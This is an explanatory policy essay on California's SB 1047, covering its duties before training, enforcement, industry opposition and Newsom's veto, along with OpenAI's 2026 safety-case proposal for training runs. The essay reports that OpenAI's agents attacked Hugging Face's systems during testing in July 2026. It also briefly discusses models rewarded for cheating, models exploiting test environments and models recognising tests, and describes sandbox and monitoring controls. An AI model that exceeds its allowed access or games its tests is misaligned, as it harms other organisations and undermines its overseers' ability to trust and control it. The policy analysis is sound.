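### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in 2026

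On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

A safety case is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and argues that both governments and companies could use them for AI. A safety case usually covers a system that is about to enter service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to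 deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies the method earlier, while the developer is still training the model.

Its first guidelines cover three areas, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported:

- Alignment, which means training the model to act as its developers intend. Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop.
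- Containment. Developers should use checkpoints from the current run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and repair whatever gaps they find.
- Monitoring. A live system should watch for harmful actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a company's internal or public use of the model. They are much more specific than anything in SB 1047, which did not mention sandboxes or explicitly require live monitoring.

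OpenAI's proposal would also place a heavier burden on developers than the SB 1047 protocol. In a safety case, a developer has to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, whereas under the bill it had to explain how it would find out whether its model was dangerous. However, the developer would already have a model to test, because reinforcement learning on a large language model normally begins after the first, longest stage of training. The proposal therefore avoids most of the objection about untrained models, but it does not cover theft or misbehaviour during that first stage, for which SB 1047 would have required preparations.

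The objection remains partly valid, because each further round of training can produce abilities that the last set of tests did not reveal. OpenAI acknowledged this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying that new complexity at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Opponents of SB 1047 had cited much the same difficulty as a reason not to require a protocol, but OpenAI still thought that developers should have to produce these documents, even though it expected them to be imperfect.

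By November OpenAI was applying some of this to itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. The only evidence outsiders have of how demanding the reviews are comes from OpenAI.

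Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) had already called, on OpenAI's behalf, for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A later proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, was less definite. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they suggested that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set threshold of ability. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal left open how to enforce the thresholds and what part governments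 would play.

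## Enforcement before any harm has occurred

Suppose a company carries out the $139 million training run from the earlier example without a protocol, a way to shut the model down or any special security. Ninety days later the model is finished, nobody has stolen it, and it has harmed nobody. The company has plainly broken section 22603(a) of SB 1047. Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to comply, but probably could not have fined it.

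### What the Attorney General could ask for

Section 22606 let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the bill. To win a civil penalty from a developer, however, the state had to show that the violation did one of the following, on or after 1 January 2026:

- caused death or bodily harm to another person;
- caused harm to property;
- caused theft or misappropriation of property;
- constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

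These conditions were much easier to meet than the definition of critical harm, because a single injury or a small amount of damage was enough. The last two could also have applied before release. The bill did not specify whose property had to be stolen, so a developer that neglected security and had its model weights stolen as a result might have faced a penalty, even though the stolen property was its own.

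The bill did not define "imminent". Missing safeguards pose no danger on the first day of training, when the model's weights are close to random. Near the end of training, the Attorney General could have argued that a very capable model with no shutdown procedure was an imminent threat. But the Attorney General would have needed evidence of what the model could do, and a company that had skipped its protocol might not have run the tests to provide it.

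The maximum penalty was a share of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at market prices at the time of training. For the run in the example:

first violation: 10% × $139 million = $13.9 million

each later violation: 30% × $139 million = $41.7 million

The bill did not explain how to count violations. If a court had treated the lack of security, a shutdown capability and a protocol as three violations, the maximum penalty would have been $97.3 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

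Even so, $13.9 million pays for only nine days of a 90-day training run. If finishing its safeguards would have left a company's chips idle for longer than that, paying the maximum fine for a first violation would have been cheaper than waiting.

For a company that had caused no harm, the main risk was an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction had no such conditions. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to make the company put the safeguards in place, and perhaps to halt training until it had. At about $1.5 million per idle day, a ten-day halt would have cost more than the largest fine for a first violation.

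An injunction would not have been automatic. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". Courts are often readier to grant one to a public official enforcing a statute than to a private litigant, so the bar may have been somewhat lower than he suggested. The Attorney General could also have sought legal costs, a formal declaration that the company had broken the law, and damages, although damages compensate for a loss and nobody would yet have suffered one.

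### How a breach could have come to light

The Attorney General had to learn of a breach before acting on it. The bill did not require a developer to announce the start of a training run, and the developer had to submit a signed statement of compliance only after releasing the model or using it for something other than training or testing.

The bill required a developer to publish its protocol before training, so an outsider could have noticed if there wasn't one. But a missing protocol would have proved a breach only if the outsider also knew that the company was training a covered model. If a company had published a protocol, outsiders could not easily have told whether its staff were following it.

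Audits could have revealed breaches before any harm occurred. From 2026, the bill would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year, whether or not it had released the model. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported in detail on the developer's compliance, any breaches and its internal controls. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy of the report, send that copy to the Attorney General, and give the Attorney General the full text on request.

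This arrangement had weaknesses. A three-month training run could start and finish between two audits. The Government Operations Agency did not have to issue its binding rules for auditors until 1 January 2027, a year after the audits were due to begin. Because the developer chose the auditor, an auditor that wanted to be hired again had a reason to be lenient. The bill punished auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the rules, but the fines were on the same modest scale as those for cluster operators.

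California is again considering outside checks on AI companies. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require external evaluators at these companies and independent verification of their safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked about requiring a kill switch and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents. The agencies' recommendations are due by 16 November.

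SB 1047 would have required companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which would have exposed some breaches, but only after something had gone wrong. An incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, through events such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls. The careless company in the example might have had nothing to report, because a control it never installed probably wouldn't count as having failed.

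The state would learn of a breach most quickly if an employee reported it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Section 22607 of the enrolled bill prohibited developers from stopping employees from reporting a suspected breach to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against them for doing so. The protection extended to company officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of covered models. It also covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other duties and the employer had broken no law.

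The bill required the company to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company had to send employees who did so monthly updates on its investigation and, at least quarterly, share the complaint with directors and officers not implicated in it. An engineer who noticed in the second week of a training run that nobody could shut the model down could have reported it inside or outside the company while most of the run was still ahead.

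### The remedies in the summer drafts

The June 2024 version of the bill allowed harsher remedies. According to the Assembly privacy committee, a court could order the company to delete the model and its weights, order a full shutdown, or award damages to people who had been harmed, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The state could separately seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or up to 30% for a later violation.

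The 3 July version of SB 1047 based the penalty only on the cost of computing and let the state seek it for any breach from 2026 onwards, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The careless company would therefore have risked the $13.9 million fine as soon as it started training. Injunctions were harder to get, because a court could order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

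The summer drafts also gave the job of watching for breaches to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office planned at that stage. It would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The committee's June amendments would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was the closest the later drafts came to requiring permission. The July print replaced the certificate requirement with a yearly audit that developers did not have to pass.

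### Anthropic's case for liability

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature changed it substantially. The company agreed that AI might soon enable catastrophes and that the market gave developers too little reason to prevent them. But it objected to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state decides what a good protocol must contain and sues companies that fall short before any harm has occurred.

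The letter mainly argued that nobody yet knew what a good protocol contained. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The letter called such policies "wet clay" and said that a state office with no experience of building frontier models might lock in the wrong practices. Regulators can prescribe safety measures in a mature industry, but safety measures for frontier models were still being researched.

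Anthropic proposed that the law should rely on deterrence instead. A developer could decide what went into its protocol, but would have to write, publish and implement one. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to do so, made materially false statements about its protocol, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had directly caused the damage.

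The letter explained why this should apply to AI when it does not apply to ordinary tools. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with an attack, so it is fair to expect the developer to investigate how people might misuse the model and to take reasonable precautions.

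Under the proposal, the state could still have taken some action against the careless company, because it had published no protocol. But if the company had published a two-page protocol that promised very little, and had kept to it, the state could not have acted until the risk became imminent or the catastrophe happened.

Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and replace deletion with "full securing", in which the developer would destroy all but a few heavily protected copies of the weights. It also asked for narrower whistleblower protections, arguing that the broad wording could lead to leaks of trade secrets for reasons that had little to do with catastrophes. This worry seems overstated. The bill protected disclosures to two state offices, not to newspapers or competitors, and the final text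 required those offices to remove confidential information before publishing a complaint.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Liability works by making a company expect to pay for the harm it does. It works badly if the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because a bankrupt company pays only what it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A $50 million safeguard would remove the risk.

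expected loss to the public: $200 billion ÷ 1,000 = $200 million

expected loss to the company: $20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million

The safeguard is well worth its price to the public but not to the company. The company has some reason to prevent a disaster that would cost it everything. But it has no more reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $20 billion one, and the largest disasters were the reason for the bill.

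SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by limiting how developers could avoid liability. A developer could have trained its model in a subsidiary with few assets, so the bill required courts to disregard such a structure and hold the related companies jointly liable if they had set it up "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". The bill also voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to customers. Even with these rules, a group of companies could not be made to pay more than it owned.

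Compulsory insurance would help more, if insurers could price the risk and refused to cover careless developers. Anthropic (2024) listed insurance regulation among the possible incentives in a second letter, to Newsom, on 21 August. But insurers would have had little past experience on which to base their prices.

Damages and court judgments also cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in a biological attack or the theft of model weights. If smaller accidents reliably came first, the resulting lawsuits might lead developers to take more care in time. A law that relies on this assumes that the first serious accident will be one that the company can pay for and the public can recover from.

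Fines imposed before any harm avoid the problem of bankruptcy, because the company can afford them and owes them whether or not harm follows. They still have to be large enough to change the company's decision. In the example, even a fine of $13.9 million that was certain to be imposed would not have persuaded the company to spend $50 million on the safeguard, but an order to stop training until the safeguard was in place might have.

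Anthropic's point that the state may require the wrong safeguards remains unanswered, but it applies to some of the duties before training more than others. Whether a company's biological tests were good enough was an open research question in 2024, and a judge could easily have got it wrong. Enforcement before harm makes most sense for duties that don't depend on unsettled research, such as being able to stop a training run. Anthropic's proposal would have given up early enforcement of those duties too, unless a company had promised to meet them in its own protocol.

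Anthropic wrote in its August letter that it thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might become appropriate in as little as two to three. By those estimates, serious misuse could become possible before the rules were in place.

### The August compromise

The amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, and Calvin explained that they limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk to address concerns about premature enforcement. He also reported that the bill no longer included a penalty for perjury. Instead, the law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply to the new statements of compliance.

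| | Print of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For any breach | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent risk |
| Injunction | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent risk | For any breach, if the court's usual conditions are met |
| Deletion or full shutdown | Named as possible orders | Not named, but a court may grant "any other relief" it thinks appropriate |
| Advice to the Attorney General on breaches | From the Frontier Model Division | No office has this task |
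| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Overall, the changes weakened enforcement, though not in every respect. They swapped the conditions on penalties and injunctions, so the state lost the power to fine a company that had hurt nobody but gained a better chance of getting an injunction against it. They also moved the start of audits two years earlier. The loss of the Division probably mattered more than its critics or supporters acknowledged. No one took over its duty to read developers' filings and report problems to the Attorney General, though its other tasks, including setting thresholds and issuing guidance, went to the Government Operations Agency.

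Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It expected the burden on companies of its size to be manageable, and thought the bill would push developers to invest in the science of reducing risk.

Anthropic's remaining objections were mostly about enforcement before harm. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic was also uneasy about the audits. Companies did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but auditors had to follow binding rules from a state agency and judge compliance with every requirement, including the vague ones about reasonable care. A demanding agency might have used the auditors to bring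 back some of the prescriptive standards that the amendments had removed.

Anthropic read the injunction power correctly, although an Attorney General who overreached would still have had to convince a judge. Without that power, the state would have had to wait until somebody was hurt or in imminent danger before it could do much about a company that ignored the duties that applied before training, so those duties would have been close to voluntary during the period they were meant to cover.

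### Reasonable care in court

The four considerations for judging reasonable care, which range from the quality of the protocol to the developer's rigour in managing risks, began as material for jury instructions. The June drafts required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions based on a similar list, and the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore those instructions. The legislature then moved the considerations into section 22606, which made them relevant in every case about a developer's care under section 22603.

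In July, Anthropic had suggested a narrower clause that would have made the quality of the protocol a factor only once a catastrophe had occurred. The enrolled version had no such limit, so the Attorney General could have cited a poor protocol when seeking an injunction before training had finished, as well as in a lawsuit after a disaster.

Suppose that criminals use two companies' models in separate attacks. The first company had an excellent protocol but skipped one of the required tests to meet a launch date. The second followed its protocol fully, but the protocol had no test for the kind of attack that happened, although most competitors ran one. The first company does badly on faithfulness and the second on quality and comparison, so neither could defend itself just by producing its protocol. A third company that had written a thorough protocol, followed it and looked hard for new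 dangers would have a good defence, even if its model had also been used in an attack.

The considerations applied only where the bill required reasonable care, as it did for the adequacy of testing and the catch-all duty to take other appropriate measures. They could not have helped a company that started training without a shutdown capability or without any protocol, because the duties to have these contained no such standard. The Attorney General would have had to prove only that the company had started training without them.

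## The opposition and the governor's veto

By the end of August 2024, SB 1047's opponents included Meta, Google, OpenAI, start-up investors, trade associations and several California Democrats in Congress. In their letters, they wrote mostly about what might happen after a developer released a model. They raised fewer and different objections to the duties before training.

### Liability after release

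In a letter of 25 June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued that the bill would make developers liable for situations they were not equipped to prevent, and so discourage them from publishing their models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". More than 130 founders signed a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes both statements.

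CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a notice urging the Assembly to vote no, compared the bill to a law making engine designers guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The comparison misdescribes the enrolled bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The Chamber made a better point when it asked whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could not rule out that a stranger would one day use its model for a weapon. Negligence law does allow activities that carry some risk, such as selling cars. But courts had little experience weighing a small chance of mass casualties against the ordinary benefits of a chatbot, so a developer could not have been confident how they would rule.

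Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the bill held AI companies to the same standard as the makers of nearly every other product in America, and that the companies were alarmed because "liability is alien to tech". Calvin told Government Technology that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good reason should be ready to answer for the consequences.

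Wiener also maintained that developers were already liable under existing law. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this in its August letter, arguing that software companies usually have contracts with their users and that courts tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship. That may be true of customers, but the victims of a biological weapon have no contract with the developer, and their loss is not financial. The argument is stronger for a cyberattack that costs strangers money but causes no physical damage.

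Y Combinator's letter also claimed that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this claim, which rested on the bill's penalty for perjury. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but objected that executives would be swearing to guesses about risk. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, though the lawyers would probably have given the same advice even without the penalty.

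### Duties before anything is on sale

Early in the year, the main complaint about duties before training concerned the safety determination in the first drafts. CalChamber (2024) raised it in the opening sentence of a coalition letter on 26 March, and the determination gave rise to the catch-22 objection. Legislators removed the determination in June. By 23 August, the Chamber's notice listed "the timing of training" among the concerns that amendments had "touched on", and it contained little about what a developer must do before a training run, apart from the shutdown duty.

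Andreessen Horowitz argued more generally that American law has usually left technology companies free to research and build, and has regulated them only when they offered something to consumers. Even strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for defects whether or not it was careless, applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed. SB 1047 would have regulated developers "even if they never commercialize or sell" a model.

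This is a largely accurate description of how the United States regulates software, but a weak reason to continue that way. Strict product liability mainly protects people from what companies put on the market, and a model can be stolen or misbehave during a test without being sold. Similarly, a laboratory that carelessly lets a pathogen escape is not excused because it never sold the pathogen.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the shutdown duty on commercial grounds. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee, 2024), she predicted that entrepreneurs would avoid basing products on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". Yet companies were already building products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw.

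Opponents also said that start-ups would have to meet these duties, but the investors' evidence for this was poor. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but it cited the total that some companies had raised from investors, whereas the bill's threshold concerned the computing for a single model. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations to suggest how many the bill would soon cover. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these three had reached it over their entire training. Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and he was right about nearly all of them.

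### Leaving it to the federal government

OpenAI (2024) hardly discussed the bill's contents in its letter to Wiener of 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. If states competed for the few qualified people, he wrote, they would dilute that expertise. He thought states should concentrate on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

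Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was almost literally true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, but only to argue that the federal government should handle the subject. He did not call any of the duties unworkable.

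Kwon's argument depended on there being a federal law or a good prospect of one. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, the first gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing tests and guidance, the second widened access to AI research, and the third supported AI education. None of the provisions he described would have required a developer to do anything before a training run. He also relied on international declarations, voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden. Wiener had already pointed out that the Republican Party was promising to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI was still calling for mandatory national rules in 2026.

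Members of Congress, whose job includes writing federal law, also objected to the bill. Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August to set out their concerns, and OpenAI noted that they had taken the rare step of encouraging a veto. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then wrote to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, after the amendments. They said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but thought the state should defer to the federal government in this case. A California law could not stop somebody in another state from publishing a model that Californians would then download. They preferred to address weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls would help against biological weapons, but not against cyberattacks or the theft of a model.

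Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional argument, that the bill burdened interstate commerce too heavily for the little good it would do. It also pointed out that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could escape the bill by moving away. If that was right, it mattered most for the duties before training, because a company with its staff and chips in Texas can train a model without doing anything in California, but can't sell it to Californians without doing something there. A San Francisco company that rented chips in Texas would have had a weaker case, since it would still be making its decisions about the training run in California.

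Wiener doubted that companies would leave. He said at Y Combinator that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus, and added, "That did not happen."

### Regulating models or regulating uses

Many opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. In the joint letter NetChoice published, eight organisations said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wanted narrower rules on matters such as deepfake pornography. Fei-Fei Li, who had warned about the kill switch, thought the bill would harm American AI in general. Daniel Jeffries, the head of the start-up Kentaurus AI, told Fortune (2024) that practical laws deal with use cases such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams.

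The argument for this view is that a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can help a chemistry student and a criminal, and whoever deploys it usually knows the setting better than its developer does. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already bans making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks with any tool.

But criminal law works mainly by threatening punishment, which is unlikely to stop somebody who is prepared to kill thousands of people. Starting with developers is also more practical, because only a few companies could afford to train a covered model, while anyone might misuse one. A legislature can both punish misuse and regulate developers, just as the law makes stealing explosives a crime and also requires quarries to lock them up.

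Some opponents doubted that the harms the bill aimed to prevent were real risks. Lofgren wrote that the bill neglected demonstrated harms, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. In its letter, NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and therefore pose no existential threat. But none of the bill's critical harms required a model that teaches itself. NetChoice was right that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but the models the bill was meant for did not exist yet. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far short of a critical harm, but it showed that a model under test could break into another company's systems.

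Open-source developers' opinions varied more than the letters suggest. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was in line with positions his company had taken, but he criticised the bill's approach.

### The supporters' case

Wiener's main argument was that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", a reply quoted in *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. He thought the commitments needed the force of law because, as he said in hearings, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

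This argument is strongest for the period before release. Outsiders can test a released model, and journalists or competitors may notice if a company's claims about it are false. During training, almost everyone who can tell whether the company is keeping its promises works there.

The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also counted more than 70 academic researchers, several unions and over 120 employees of leading AI companies as supporters (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). A researcher at one leading company told The Nation (2024) that colleagues working on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and were annoyed by Anthropic's July letter.

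Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of internal safety procedures. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The example does not match SB 1047's provisions very well, because no model of that time would have reached 10^26 operations, and the lapse occurred at deployment. The bill's whistleblower protections did extend to smaller models, but only for reports of a breach of the law or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The example better supports Kokotajlo's broader claim that companies under pressure may not follow their own procedures.

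The sponsors also cited a poll, commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, that found 77% support among California voters. The question described safety tests *before release*, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of duties before training. In a poll for the Chamber of Commerce, 28% were in favour and 46% against after being told that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Neither poll is very useful as a measure of opinion on the bill itself.

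### Newsom's first argument: small models may be as dangerous

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. The first was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

The governor was right that the bill left a gap. It would not have covered a small model built to design viruses, however dangerous, and opponents had been making the same point since the spring.

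But if small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is to cover them as well, and the argument gives no reason to exempt large ones. Newsom evidently did not want a broader bill, since he worried in the same passage about curtailing innovation. Covering every model that might be dangerous would have brought in universities and small companies, which the cost threshold was meant to spare.

Any better measure for the duties before training would also have to be something the developer knows in advance, perhaps the kind of data it plans to use. Newsom did not suggest such a measure, but a rule for models trained on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, for example, would have covered some of the small models that worried him.

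The bill could have given people a false sense of security, as Newsom argued, but he offered no evidence that it would. People could equally overestimate how much voluntary commitments protect them.

### Newsom's second argument: the setting in which a system works

Newsom's second complaint was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This was an argument for regulating uses of AI, and Newsom had already acted on it, writing that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI.

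Newsom judged risk by how people deploy a system, so his argument does not address dangers that arise before deployment. A model checkpoint on a company's server has no users, makes no decisions about anyone and may process no sensitive data. It would seem harmless by his test, but its theft could be disastrous.

| Situation | Would SB 1047 have applied? | Would a law about high-risk settings apply? |
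|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a covered model's weights during training | Yes | No, because nobody has deployed the model |
| A covered model attacks outside computers during a test | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| A user asks a covered chatbot for help with a biological weapon | Yes | Probably not, because a chatbot is an ordinary setting |
| A small model decides who gets a loan | No | Yes |
| A business uses a covered model to sort its email | Yes, to the developer; no, to the business | No |

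The third case is a problem for Newsom's approach. Someone who wants help with a weapon is likely to use whatever capable model is easiest to reach, which may well be one most people use for homework and recipes. A law that focused on high-risk settings would put its strictest rules on hospitals and banks and might miss this user.

Newsom's description of the bill is misleading about businesses that used a covered model for a basic function. They would have had no duties, because the bill regulated whoever trained the model. His complaint does fit the developer of a very large but harmless model, who could no longer claim an exemption after the June amendments.

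### Newsom's third argument: evidence first

Newsom also wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, which presumably means a study of how quickly AI abilities are growing and where they are heading. He added that a California-only law might well be justified, but that it had to rest on evidence and science. He pointed to the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The California Chamber of Commerce had likewise suggested, in its request for a veto, that the state might build on the institute's standards.

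Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no benchmarks for the safety tests it called for. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage and that the bill would make companies follow guidance nobody had written yet, though the final text required developers only to consider such guidance. After the amendments, she and Eshoo still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

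This was a serious objection to the testing duties. In 2024 no test could reliably show that a model would not help someone build a weapon, and a developer might have spent a great deal on poor tests. The objection is much weaker against the other two main duties. RAND's study already contained detailed advice on protecting a model's weights, and a company does not need a validated benchmark to list its running copies and decide who may stop them.

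Newsom's demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with his agreement that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Evidence about a disaster that has never happened has to come from tests, near misses and trends, and much of it belongs to the companies. SB 1047 would have made them keep test records, report incidents and publish their protocols. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the new public reporting requirements because they would reveal more about the "true risks" of these systems. If Newsom wanted better evidence, he had a reason to keep at least that part of the bill.

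### What the message left out

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty or the cybersecurity duty. He described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" but did not say what was wrong with any of them. He also did not address the opponents' two most prominent complaints, about liability and open models, and he rejected OpenAI's view that states should leave the subject to the federal government.

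The governor seems to have agreed with the bill on the third duty. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state should have "proactive" guardrails, but he did not say who should adopt the protocols or whether they should do so before training. Legislators who wanted to try again could tell from his message that he disliked the bill's scope, but not whether he would accept any of its three main duties in a law with a different scope.

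### Reactions, and why Newsom may have decided as he did

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and called it "patently absurd" to suggest the bill had no basis in evidence. He complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while the text could still be changed. Calvin called the decision a dangerous gamble with public safety.

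CalChamber thanked Newsom. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, said the bill would have stifled innovation. She asked that new rules follow national standards and that the state enforce the laws that already prohibit many of the worst uses of AI.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which meant 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The final bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. The 30 November deadline passed without an override.

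Apart from his veto message, the best evidence of Newsom's reasons is what he said in public beforehand. At a symposium in May, he warned lawmakers against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object", but said that the state had an obligation to lead. In September he told a technology conference that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He also told the Los Angeles Times that a decision on a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was" (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). These remarks suggest that he was undecided until late and worried about the effect on the industry, but they do not show which argument persuaded him.

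Explanations of the veto based on influence are conjecture. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The industry did lobby hard, and Nancy Pelosi, a powerful member of Newsom's party, opposed the bill, but neither fact proves why he vetoed it. One small clue is that the veto message contains the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", which Lofgren had used in an August letter to describe the governance she supported. Newsom's staff may have drawn on her letter, which would fit his emphasis on evidence, but the match could be a coincidence.

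The governor's views on the separate duties are also hard to establish. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state design safeguards for deploying AI, which suggests that he was not thinking mainly about training. Two years later, he asked state agencies how the law might require a kill switch, so either he had never objected to that duty in particular or he had changed his mind.

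## What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

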